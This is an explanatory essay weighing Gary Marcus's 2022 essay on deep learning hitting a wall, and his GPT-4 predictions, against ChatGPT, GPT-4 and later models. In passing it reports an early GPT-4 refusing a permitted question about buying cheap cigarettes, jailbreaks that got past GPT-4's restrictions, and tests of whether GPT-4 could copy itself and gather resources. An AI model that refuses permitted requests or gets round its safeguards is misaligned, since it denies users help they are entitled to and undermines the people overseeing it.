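# ChatGPT and GPT-4 as tests of Gary Marcus's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall

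## What did Marcus's 2022 essay claim, and how could new models test it?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus on 10 March 2022. Deep learning means training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes until the program's outputs fit the examples. Marcus argued that making these networks bigger would not make them trustworthy or able to reason. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the model GPT-4 in March 2023. Critics said the two releases had refuted his argument, but Marcus said they had confirmed it.

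Marcus came to the subject from psychology. His dissertation, on children who say "goed" for "went", disputed the view that a neural network without rules could explain such errors. He later founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016, and wrote *Rebooting AI* with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. He had used the image of a wall before his 2022 essay. *Deep Learning*, his 2018 paper, said that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", an idea he traced back to 2012. In 2018 he was mostly worried about networks that recognise images or play video games. He allowed that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for other techniques, but real systems have to cope with cases unlike those in their training data.

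By 2022 Marcus was mainly criticizing large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text. The best known was OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. Its developers believed that scaling up such models would bring further progress, and Marcus's essay is largely an argument against that belief.

### The three claims

Marcus was more cautious about scaling in the essay's text than in its title, which states without qualification that deep learning is hitting a wall. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning", and put "perhaps" before his remark about diminishing returns. The title suggests that progress will stop, but this sentence predicts only that further progress may take more resources. Marcus gave no date, model size or test score for the wall.

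His claim about trustworthiness was bolder and easier to check. He wrote that bigger models become more fluent, but that the gains falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. In the later dispute, factuality meant how far what a model states is true, and a hallucination meant a fluent statement by a model that is false or made up. In one of Marcus's examples, GPT-3 wrote that someone died after drinking a glass of cranberry and grape juice.

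Marcus's third claim was that trustworthy general AI will very likely need symbol manipulation, which means applying explicit rules to symbols, as algebra, logic and ordinary programs do. He illustrated it with the equations x = y + 2 and y = 12. A program substitutes 12 for y and gets 14, and the same procedure works for any other number, whether or not it resembles earlier examples. A neural network learns from examples, and in Marcus's view it does well on cases similar to them but makes mistakes on cases that differ more. His remedy was to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, an approach known as neurosymbolic or hybrid AI. His reasons were that much human knowledge already exists in symbolic form, that neural networks still struggled with arithmetic, that symbols suit long chains of reasoning and formal checking, and that nobody can see clearly why a neural network gives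 the answer it does.

Marcus drew some evidence for this from games. In the NetHack Challenge, a 2021 contest in a dungeon game whose map is new every time, a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one. He also counted AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, as a hybrid, because it combined neural networks with a rule-governed search through possible moves. This definition is broad, since he described virtually all software as symbol manipulation. A language model that passes a sum to a calculator would seem to qualify too, and its success would then support his view.

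### Scaling laws and Marcus's objections to them

Pure scaling means improving a model only by adding parameters, data and computing power. The case for it rested on scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how a model's prediction error falls as those quantities grow. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and recorded the loss of each, a measure of prediction error that is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next.

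For models with ample data they found

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and N_c a constant. The exponent is small, so the gains are slow. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a cut of 5 per cent. To halve the loss by size alone would take a model roughly 9,000 times larger. Data and computing power follow curves of the same shape.

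The law therefore implies diminishing returns. Kaplan and colleagues said this themselves, and a recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), interprets the small exponents the same way. The people Marcus was arguing with already agreed that each further gain takes more resources than the last, so his claim is in dispute only if he meant that the abilities people want from a model would soon stop improving, or improve too little to be worth the money.

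Marcus argued that predicting words is not the same as comprehending them, so a falling loss does not show that a model understands more. He also argued that the scaling laws are observations about past models and might not keep holding, much like Moore's law in chip-making, which held for decades and then arguably slowed.

Kaplan and colleagues had conceded much of both points. They left open whether a lower loss would bring better results on real language tasks. They added, though, that smooth progress in loss might hide sudden changes in ability, which would count against Marcus. They had no solid theory of why the laws hold. They also knew that the curves must flatten, since human text is never fully predictable, and that their own equations contradicted each other if extended far enough. Under their recipe, ten times the computing power called for a model about five times larger but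 only twice the data. Eventually, the loss predicted from computing power would fall below the lowest loss possible with so little data. They put that point near 10,000 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day), with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way.

### What the Gopher and LaMDA papers found

Marcus relied on two papers for his claim about trustworthiness. The earlier, *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), introduced Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The team trained six models, from 44 million parameters up to Gopher, on the same amount of text from the same data, so that any difference between them came from size and the computing power that goes with it. They then compared Gopher with the best of the smaller models on 152 tasks. Gopher did better by more than 25 per cent on 79 tasks, better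 by a smaller margin on 57, and no better on 16.

The paper's results on reasoning support Marcus most. Larger models did little better at mathematics and logic, and Gopher scored below smaller models on high-school mathematics and abstract algebra. For some such tasks, the team wrote, "it is unlikely that scale alone will lead to performance breakthroughs". Common sense improved only modestly with size, partly because the small models were already fairly good at it. The results on toxicity were mixed. Larger models answered toxic prompts with more toxic text, but without such prompts their output was no more toxic than that of smaller models, and they were better at recognising toxic text.

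The Gopher models' results on truthfulness go against Marcus's essay, which listed it among the measures on which scaling falters. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite answers based on popular misconceptions, and in several earlier families of models, the larger models had done worse on it. The Gopher family's scores were poor but rose with size. On the multiple-choice version, the model with 1.4 billion parameters got 21.7 per cent right, the one with 7.1 billion got 23.0 and Gopher itself got 29.5, where guessing would give 22.6. With ten worked examples before the question, Gopher reached 43.7 per cent.

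A fact-checking test in the same paper partly supports Marcus. Larger models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but beyond about a billion parameters, they got no better at telling false claims from claims that couldn't be judged from the information they had. A larger model can thus get more facts right and still confuse missing information with falsehood, and this confusion may be one source of hallucinations.

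Gopher was also a poor test of the limits of scaling. In the same month as the essay, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the large models of the day had been trained on far too little text for their size. They found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they built Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and used the same computing budget as Gopher but four times the data. It beat Gopher across a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, it averaged 67.5 per cent, against 60 for Gopher. At least some of the faltering that Marcus saw therefore came from how DeepMind had divided its computing budget between model size and training data.

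The other paper, Google's *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), compared dialogue models with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters. One of its measures was groundedness: among responses that make claims about the outside world, the share that authoritative sources support. Marcus overstated the paper's conclusion when he wrote that it found bigger models of this type more fluent "but no more trustworthy". Size alone did little for safety. It did improve groundedness, though less than it improved the general quality of the conversation, and it left the models well short of human performance.

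The team made larger gains by training LaMDA further on examples that paid workers had rated or corrected, and by teaching it to consult a search system, a calculator and a translator before it answered. In one conversation, the plain model drafted a reply saying that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, although he was active until the late 1960s and her first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s. After two searches found nothing to support the claim, the full system replaced it with a fact from a museum page, that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement. Groundedness reached 73.2 per cent, still far below the score of people using the same tools.

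So LaMDA supports Marcus's claim about pure scaling more than his claim about deep learning as a whole. The search system and the calculator are ordinary rule-following software, which fits his case for hybrids. The training on human ratings is more deep learning, aimed at a different goal.

### What changed in ChatGPT and GPT-4

ChatGPT was not a clean test of scaling, which would compare a model with a much larger one that OpenAI had made in the same way. In the week after its release, AIwire (2022) described it as a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5, a series of models trained on text and code, and as a sibling of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI system. OpenAI stated in its launch post that the underlying GPT-3.5 model had finished training in early 2022, around the time of the essay that ChatGPT supposedly refuted.

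What turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT was human-feedback training, further training that rewards a model for answers people prefer (its technical name is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had described the method for InstructGPT. It has three steps:

1. Contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them.
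2. Contractors rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will like best.
3. The language model practises on new prompts and adjusts its parameters to earn higher scores from the reward model.

People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3's. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing on top of the 3,640 already used to train GPT-3.

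This shows that a chatbot can become far more useful without getting larger, so ChatGPT's success is weak evidence about whether scaling works. It also shows that deep learning can improve by a method that is neither pure scaling nor symbol manipulation, a possibility the essay gives little attention. But the answers people prefer aren't necessarily more truthful. On TruthfulQA, the 1.3-billion-parameter model whose answers people liked so much did slightly worse than an untuned model of the same size.

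Marcus had seen the method at work before ChatGPT existed. As an example of "authoritative nonsense", he quoted an answer from OpenAI's InstructGPT about how eating a sock helps the brain after meditation. Ouyang and colleagues had already published the answer among examples of the model's simple mistakes. The
question had asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. Marcus left out the answer's closing statement that no hard scientific evidence supports any of this.

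GPT-4 was a new model and a better candidate for a test of scale, but OpenAI withheld the information such a test would need. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a network trained to predict text and then trained further on human feedback. Citing competition and safety, the company did not disclose the model's size, computing power, data make-up or training details. Outsiders could see that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5, but they could not tell how much of the improvement came from scale. Later reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before answering, pose the same difficulty.

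One clue in the report is that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of computer code before the run was complete, using models trained with far less computing power. Kaplan and colleagues had placed the possible breakdown of their laws at only about three times GPT-3's computing power, so there was a real chance that the trend would fail. The result counts against Marcus's suspicion that the laws might soon give out, but it doesn't answer his other objection, that loss doesn't measure comprehension. The other clue comes from comparing GPT-4 before and after human feedback. Its skill at exams came mostly from the initial training, while most of its gain on TruthfulQA came from the feedback.

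Exam and benchmark scores are also less reliable when a model's training data contains the test questions or their answers, a problem called contamination. OpenAI found a minority of the exam questions it used in GPT-4's training data. For each exam, it calculated one score with those questions and one without them, and reported the lower. Outsiders could not repeat that check without the training data.

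### What would count for and against each claim

The claim about hybrids is the hardest to settle with a single release. If a new model still makes things up, that fits the claim, but a later change to neural networks alone might fix the problem.

| Claim in the essay | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling may be nearing diminishing returns | With the method unchanged, much larger models bring little or no gain on useful tasks | With the method unchanged, larger models keep making substantial gains on useful tasks |
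| Size improves fluency but not truthfulness, reasoning or common sense | Larger models write better but make as many false statements and reasoning errors, until developers change the training or add tools | Larger models become more truthful and reason better on uncontaminated tests, before human-feedback training and without tools |
| Trustworthy general AI will need neurosymbolic methods | Neural networks alone stay unreliable on unfamiliar problems, and systems with explicit symbol manipulation do not | A neural network with no symbolic component becomes reliable across unfamiliar problems |

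## What did Marcus predict for GPT-4, and did it come true?

Marcus made seven "dark predictions" about OpenAI's next model in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, which he posted on 25 December 2022. He first guaranteed that "minds will be blown", and said he expected GPT-4 to eclipse ChatGPT and solve many of the individual items in existing tests. He knew several people who had tried the model, which OpenAI later disclosed had finished training in August 2022. But he expected it to have GPT-3's faults, because he had heard that its design was essentially the same.

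### Errors that are hard to foresee

Marcus's first prediction was that GPT-4 would be a "bull in a china shop", making a significant number of stupid errors that users would struggle to anticipate. This came true. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the company itself warned that the model made simple reasoning errors that seemed out of keeping with its competence in other areas. One test question asked for the surname of an American guitarist and singer named Elvis who was the son of an actor. GPT-4 chose Presley, but the right answer was Perkins.

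OpenAI's data suggest that human-feedback training made GPT-4's confidence a poorer guide to such errors. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80 per cent of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 80 per cent. GPT-4 was well calibrated on a sample of MMLU exam questions before the training, but much less so afterwards. It did follow users' wishes better than GPT-3.5, its predecessor. In a blind comparison on 5,214 prompts, raters preferred GPT-4's answers 70.2 per cent of the time. Marcus had allowed for this, writing that GPT-4 would "often do what you want, sometimes not".

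### Exam results and reasoning

Marcus's second prediction was that GPT-4's reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world would stay unreliable, especially in longer and more complex scenarios. He expected it either to refuse medical questions or to occasionally answer them with plausible but dangerous nonsense.

OpenAI gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 a long list of simulated exams, without training either model specially for them. A selection shows how uneven the gains were:

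| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (US lawyers) | 213 of 400, about 10th percentile | 298 of 400, about 90th percentile |
| LSAT (US law school entry) | 149, about 40th percentile | 163, about 88th percentile |
| GRE quantitative (US graduate school entry) | 147, about 25th percentile | 163, about 80th percentile |
| GRE writing | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| AP Calculus BC (advanced school mathematics) | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
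| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 36 of 150 | 30 of 150 |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment | 53% | 75% |
| Leetcode, hard programming problems | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |

The bar exam became the best known of these results, but GPT-4's reported 90th percentile is doubtful. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) points out that OpenAI gave no source for the figure and that the body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. The figure roughly matches a chart for the February sitting in Illinois, when most candidates are people who failed in July. Martínez put GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile against July candidates and about the 62nd against people taking the exam for the first time. He put it between the 45th and 48th percentiles against those who passed, and near the 15th against the same group on the essays alone.

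The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. He also questioned how they had graded the essays. But their paper gave GPT-4 a total score of 297, which Tech Brew (2024) noted was high enough to pass in every jurisdiction. GPT-3.5 had scored far lower.

GPT-4 also improved on tests of common sense, even before human-feedback training. At that stage, the base model scored 95.3 per cent on HellaSwag, a test about everyday events, against 85.5 for GPT-3.5. On WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, it scored 87.5 against 81.6. It scored 92.0 against 57.1 on grade-school mathematics problems, but that comparison is less fair because OpenAI had put some of the benchmark's practice questions into GPT-4's training data and prompted GPT-4 to write out its steps.

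None of this contradicts the second prediction, because Marcus had said GPT-4 would solve many old test items. This does count against the essay's claim about reasoning and common sense, though OpenAI's secrecy makes it unclear how much size mattered.

### Arkoudas's 21 problems

New problems test reasoning better than old exams. In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) tested GPT-4 on 21 simple problems, most of them written from scratch and the rest altered so that the model would be less likely to recognise them. He distrusted OpenAI's contamination check, which searched the training data for three random 50-character snippets from each question and could miss a reworded copy. He examined the model's explanations as well as its answers, and told it when it was wrong. By his account, GPT-4 solved none of the problems.

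Many of the failures in *GPT-4 Can't Reason* are elementary. GPT-4 multiplied 1,405 by 1,421 and got 1,996,025 instead of 1,996,505. It counted 27 negation signs as 28, and on other attempts as 50 and 54. Arkoudas told it that a woman called Mable had a measurable heart rate at 9 a.m. and died at 11 p.m., and asked whether she was alive at noon. GPT-4 replied that it was impossible to say definitively.

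A longer exchange concerned a basic rule of logic. If everything that is P is also Q, and some object is not Q, then that object cannot be P. Arkoudas asked for a counterexample, and GPT-4 gave one with even numbers as P, positive numbers as Q and −2 as the object. The example fails because not every even number is positive. GPT-4's answer mentioned this but treated it as unimportant. When Arkoudas pressed further, GPT-4 replied that there might be no counterexample. He then asked it to prove either that one exists or that none does, and it produced an invalid proof that one exists.

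Arkoudas anticipated the objection that people make mistakes too. He answered that trained reasoners correct their slips, but GPT-4 repeated its errors under questioning and seemed to lack basic concepts such as logical implication. Another objection was that a language model could hand such tasks to other programs. Arkoudas called this circular, because deciding what to hand over also takes reasoning. This answer is less convincing, because a model that is bad at multiplication may still recognise when it is needed and use a calculator.

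The 21 problems support Marcus's word "unreliable", but not Arkoudas's conclusion that GPT-4 was "utterly incapable of reasoning". Arkoudas chose the problems himself and didn't test people on them for comparison. He also acknowledged that GPT-4 might answer differently on another run. The problems show that GPT-4 failed in some cases, but give little idea of how often it would fail in ordinary use.

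### Hallucinations, before and after human feedback

Third, Marcus predicted that hallucinations would still be common and easy to induce, and would add to the risk of misinformation. He also expected the guardrails, the measures meant to stop harmful output, to be sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong.

GPT-4 hallucinated less than GPT-3.5. On OpenAI's internal tests, designed to trip models up, it scored 19 percentage points higher at avoiding false statements about the world and 29 points higher at not adding made-up details to a text it had to work from. OpenAI reported on its website that factual answers had improved by 40 per cent (quoted in Arvanitis, Sadeghi and Brewster, 2023, *Misinformation Monitor*). If the 19 points and the 40 per cent describe the same tests, GPT-3.5 scored about 48 per cent and GPT-4 about 67, so GPT-4 still failed about a third of the questions.

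TruthfulQA, a test built on popular misconceptions, shows more clearly where the improvement came from. Papers With Code 2's *Question Answering on TruthfulQA* lists GPT-3 at 21 per cent on the multiple-choice version, slightly worse than guessing. OpenAI reported about 30 per cent for an earlier version of GPT-4, which was no better than Gopher's score in 2021, and about 60 per cent after its measures against hallucination. So about 30 of the 39 points that the released GPT-4 gained over GPT-3 came with those measures.

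These measures changed what the training rewarded. OpenAI trained the reward model on ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false and on new human comparisons. It also had GPT-4 list the hallucinations in an answer, rewrite the answer without them and check the result, repeating this up to five times. OpenAI then paired the original answer with the corrected one as examples of a worse and a better reply.

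The division into 9 points and 30 is rough because OpenAI did not say exactly what the earlier version was, though it did say that the base model was only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5. It also did not check whether its human-feedback data contained questions from the test. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that other models' accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 25 per cent on average after training with human feedback. Much of OpenAI's gain therefore probably came from its specific efforts to reduce false answers.

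The same training made almost no difference on multiple-choice exam questions, where GPT-4 answered 73.7 per cent correctly before it and 74.0 per cent after. In his essay, Marcus had treated truthfulness and reasoning alike, but GPT-4's initial training brought large gains on tests of reasoning, while truthfulness hardly rose until OpenAI trained for it directly. Marcus was right about truthfulness, at least on this test of truthfulness.

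### NewsGuard's test of misinformation

NewsGuard, a company that keeps a database of false news stories, tested how easily people could use ChatGPT to spread them. In January 2023 its analysts gave the GPT-3.5 version leading prompts about 100 false stories, and it repeated 80 of them. Arvanitis and colleagues reported that the GPT-4 version repeated all 100 in March. Its replies were more detailed and persuasive, and only 23 carried a disclaimer, compared with 51 in January.

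Some prompts in this test asked for an article in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, and at least one told the model to leave out contrary evidence. A reply also counted as misinformation even if the model went on to debunk the story. The test therefore does not measure hallucination in the usual sense, and a model that is better at following instructions may do worse on it. The result does support Marcus's warning that people could use GPT-4 to produce plausible falsehoods. But when he reviewed his predictions at the end of 2024, he wrote that AI misinformation had spread, though its effects had so far been "less than I feared".

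His forecast about guardrails came true. OpenAI acknowledged that some prompts, known as jailbreaks, could still get around GPT-4's restrictions. It also said that training with human feedback could make its models overcautious. For example, an early version of GPT-4 refused to say where to buy cheap cigarettes, though the released version answered the question.

### Other programs, general intelligence and alignment

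The fourth prediction is the most doubtful. Marcus wrote that people would not be able to connect GPT-4's output reliably to other programs, such as a database or a virtual assistant. Yet OpenAI did something very similar while training GPT-4. It gave one copy of the model a written rubric and had it classify another copy's replies, for instance as a proper refusal or as harmful content, and the training program used these classifications as part of the reward. An occasional wrong classification does little harm in training, but a bank would need far greater accuracy. Marcus could therefore still say that the output was not reliable enough, though other software could plainly use it. His prediction held up better for virtual assistants. At the end of 2024, he could write that language models had not yet markedly improved products such as Amazon's Alexa.

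Marcus's fifth prediction, that GPT-4 would not be a general intelligence able to take on arbitrary tasks, was safe. OpenAI described the model as less capable than humans in many real-world situations, and it ranked below the 5th percentile on the competitive programming site Codeforces. The Alignment Research Center tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and concluded that it probably could not yet. Marcus also gave some concrete examples, writing that without outside aids GPT-4 would not drive a car reliably or beat Cicero, a Meta program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. These are the easiest statements on his list to check, but OpenAI had not claimed that GPT-4 could do either.

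The sixth prediction was that alignment, the match between what people want and what machines do, would remain unsolved. GPT-4 improved here as well. It complied with requests for forbidden content 82 per cent less often than GPT-3.5, and on a standard set of prompts it produced toxic text 0.73 per cent of the time, against 6.48 per cent for GPT-3.5. But jailbreaks still worked, and OpenAI reported at the launch that the model continued to reinforce social biases. Marcus had expected that bias would be concealed and that someone would discover it within days or months.

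### Scaling as part of the solution

Finally, Marcus predicted that scaling would prove useful "but only to a point" and that trustworthy general AI would need the kind of hybrid system he had called for in the essay. He expected researchers to shift their focus to such systems within a decade. GPT-4 could not settle this prediction, and Marcus still counted it as pending in his review at the end of 2024.

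GPT-4 provided some evidence on each side. The TruthfulQA scores suggest that more than scale was needed, but OpenAI improved them through further deep learning, with no built-in rules for reasoning. Marcus had also objected that scaling laws predict loss rather than understanding, but OpenAI used one to predict some of GPT-4's practical skill at programming. From models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, it forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. The forecasts left out the 15 hardest problems and were too optimistic about the easiest group, but were otherwise accurate.

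### Marcus's verdict

In a March 2023 post republished by Communications of the ACM, Marcus called GPT-4 both amazing and a failure. He wrote that it did "astonishingly well" on standardized tests but solved none of the core problems of truthfulness and reliability described in his earlier essay, and he thought OpenAI's list of GPT-4's limitations read like a reprise of that essay. He considered the model "only quantitatively better" than GPT-3.5, not qualitatively better. Soon afterwards, in *GPT-5 and irrational exuberance*, he wrote that none of his predictions about GPT-4 had proved incorrect.

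Marcus was right that the faults remained, but the word "quantitatively" makes the improvement sound smaller than it was. A model that doubles its score on TruthfulQA is only quantitatively better, as is any model that makes fewer errors without eliminating them. His claim that all his predictions came true is also too strong, because the fourth is doubtful and the seventh is undecided.

Marcus also called GPT-4 a step backwards for science, because OpenAI had revealed nothing about how it was built. A later review, *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), praises OpenAI for publishing test results, safety findings and limitations together. These judgements are compatible, because OpenAI disclosed the model's failures but not the design that might have explained them. Those disclosures are why OpenAI's own report can settle so much of Marcus's list of predictions.

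### How testable were the predictions?

In most of the seven predictions, Marcus said that a known fault would persist, but he rarely said how much of it would remain. GPT-4 would "still" make errors, its reasoning would be "unreliable" and hallucinations would be "common". Hallucinations in one answer out of three would count as common, and Marcus could argue that one in fifty would too. He wrote that if all seven predictions came true, the field should move on, but he did not say which results would change his own mind. The predictions were still worth making, because he was writing against what he called "tremendous optimism" about GPT-4, and anyone who expected its faults to disappear was wrong.

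Another sceptic, the blogger nostalgebraist, made a clearer prediction in late 2022. The post *gpt-4 prediction* argued that GPT-4 would not be very useful, because nobody yet knew how to apply such models. For at least a year after its commercial release, businesses would use it for the same kinds of work as GPT-3, and about as much. The blogger declined to define this precisely, but gave examples of what would prove it wrong, such as companies buying a model that could do everything they expect of a junior software developer. OpenAI was expecting dramatic revenue growth in 2023 and especially in 2024, and nostalgebraist wrote that either this projection or the prediction would come true, but not both. OpenAI's revenue did grow dramatically in those years, so by that test the prediction failed.

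In 2025 Marcus published *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*, and revealed at the end that it was his GPT-4 list with the name changed and a few lines trimmed. He wrote that he had been "right on the money" the first time. The joke fairly illustrates how long the faults had lasted. But the predictions were loose enough to fit two models released more than two years apart, even though Marcus expected the second to be "a lot better", so they are of little use for judging how good a model is. One of the lines he cut was the forecast about medical advice, which was among the more specific. The seventh prediction kept the words "within a decade", so its deadline moved from 2032 to 2035.

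In March 2026, the GitHub user davegoldblatt published a much larger attempt to score Marcus's claims, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*. It used the language models Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 testable claims from 474 of Marcus's Substack posts and compare them with the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Among the claims that could be checked, more were right than wrong, and specific, technical claims did best. The posts begin in May 2022, so the dataset leaves out the Nautilus essay.

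No human checked the verdicts. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, davegoldblatt conceded the circularity of having language models judge claims about language models. The headline figures came from Claude's judgement alone, with no published list of the evidence for each verdict. ChatGPT's scoring, which relied on AI companies' own documentation, served as a cross-check and disagreed with Claude's on borderline cases. Some commenters also objected that many of Marcus's correct claims were obvious, such as that language models make mistakes. The dataset appears to score each claim separately, so a safe claim can count as much as a bold one.

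## Why did critics say that the two releases refuted the essay?

### Ridicule before either release

The best-known attacks on the essay came months before ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mocked it in April 2022, soon after his company unveiled DALL-E 2, a program that draws pictures from written descriptions. Marcus (2025) recalled in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that Altman wrote, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, posted DALL-E 2's garbled rendering of the essay's title. On 9 April Marcus complained on Twitter that Altman, Brockman, the AI researcher Joscha Bach and Yann LeCun, Meta's AI chief, had each "ridiculed my recent title". According to Marcus in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, LeCun mocked the claim again on Facebook on 7 May, writing, among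 other jokes, that AI was not hitting a wall, and neither were cars with AI driving assistance.

None of this could have been based on ChatGPT or GPT-4, which were not released until months later. The jokes were also more about the title than the argument. In June 2022, Marcus wrote in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that he and LeCun were in "complete agreement" that scale alone was unlikely to be enough. Elon Musk was still circulating a meme about the wall in June 2024, by which time critics could point to the two releases.

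### A large advance within a year

Critics reasoned that a wall would have stopped progress, but both releases came within about a year of the essay. In November 2023, a commenter on Marcus's newsletter argued that the essay's title was wrong to say in March 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, because GPT-4 was a significant advance over GPT-3 a year later.

*Gary the Bear Doubles Down*, a February 2025 issue of the newsletter AGI Friday, also emphasizes the timing. Google announced PaLM, a large language model, the month after the essay. The newsletter's author had suspected Google of cherry-picking PaLM's answers, and admits to having been "extremely wrong". ChatGPT then shocked the general public in the same way, and GPT-4 was "markedly smarter" again. The author grants that deep learning may still hit a wall.

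Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument, though not about one critic in particular. In a June 2024 essay, excerpted in Longterm Wiki's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, he wrote that GPT-4 could write code, reason through difficult mathematics and pass college exams, which most people had considered "impenetrable walls" a few years earlier. He attributed this progress to consistent trends in scaling. According to AGI Friday's summary of his figures, GPT-2 took about 10^21 arithmetic operations to train and was like a preschooler, GPT-3 took 10^23 and was like a primary-school pupil, and GPT-4 took 10^25 and was like a smart high-school student.

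These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate, and the school ages are impressions rather than measurements. Needing a hundred times the computing power for each step is also compatible with the diminishing returns that Marcus had suggested in the essay's hedged sentence. But if the estimates are roughly right, the steps were still large, and companies clearly thought they were worth paying for.

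In March 2024, Marcus replied in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that his essay had been about obstacles to general intelligence. He acknowledged "obvious and immense progress", naming GPT-4 as an example, and said he would soften the title only slightly, to make clear that progress in some directions doesn't mean progress in all of them.

Marcus had explained the wall this way before ChatGPT came out, so he did not invent the explanation to defend his claim against it. In April 2022 he wrote that the wall was compositionality, the ability to understand a whole from its parts. His example was DALL-E 2's trouble with a picture of a red cube and a blue cube. In June he cited BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests by 442 authors, which found that scale improved some abilities but not others. He wrote that "the stuff that isn't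 scaling is the 'wall'."

On that reading, almost any model could improve enormously without refuting the claim, which makes the claim hard to test. The commenter of November 2023 thought that "approaching a wall" was easier to defend than "hitting a wall", but also rather weak, since Marcus had not said how far away the wall was. The two releases therefore count heavily against the essay's title, and against anyone who took it to mean that useful progress was about to stop.

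The blogger Scott Alexander, one of Marcus's main critics, thought that people would be too quick to declare Marcus refuted. In a passage on the *Gary Marcus* page of an archive of his blog, he imagined people predicting fifty huge advances, only one of which happens. Marcus should win that argument, but everyone would point to the one advance and say that his views had aged badly. This is a fair warning about AI news in general, but it helps Marcus less with ChatGPT and GPT-4, because large language models were the essay's main target.

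### Failures that disappear in the next model

Alexander had made a more detailed case against Marcus in *My Bet*, a June 2022 post. He described a cycle in which someone releases an AI system that does amazing things, and somebody else, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that those tasks require true intelligence. Within a few months or years, a bigger system does them. The objectors then find slightly harder tasks, and the cycle starts again.

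To test this, Alexander took prompts from two of Marcus's articles. In January 2020 Marcus had published a list of easy prompts that GPT-2 got wrong. One described putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. Alexander tried nine of these prompts on the newest version of GPT-3. It counted three trophies, said that someone from Hamburg would speak German instead of English, and warned that drinking hydrochloric acid would probably be fatal. It got five of the nine right, or seven if marked generously.

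Some of the remaining errors came partly from the prompts. Marcus thought "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" should end with "English", but the model wrote "Spanish". Alexander pointed out that native English speakers rarely tell each other that they speak English. When he asked instead for the likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, the model gave the expected answer.

He then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed in an August 2020 article by Marcus and Ernest Davis. The newer version scored 4.5 out of six. The half mark was for a story about a lawyer with a stained suit who considers wearing a bathing suit to court. The model wrote that this was inappropriate but that the judge might forgive it. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a reader of Alexander's post gave it all fifteen prompts and reported fifteen correct answers.

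Alexander attributed the improvement to size, but his comparison cannot show that size was the cause. Marcus identified the newer GPT-3 as InstructGPT, which had been trained with human feedback. GPT-3 was much larger than GPT-2, but the later improvements also came with changes in training.

A later exchange has the same problem. In 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd noted that Marcus had found errors in ChatGPT using GPT-4o, a free model from May 2024. Marcus had asked for a table of the American states with their population, area and median income, and GPT-4o left some states out. Todd tried o1, a reasoning model that cost $20 a month, and it listed all fifty. It also correctly counted the vowels in each state's name, a variation on Marcus's question about Canadian provinces. Todd concluded that Marcus was now criticising limitations that newer models had overcome, and that scaling would run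 out at some point but clearly hadn't yet. His test supports the first conclusion better than the second. As Todd himself noted, o1 had a lot of extra reinforcement learning, so its success is weak evidence about pure scaling.

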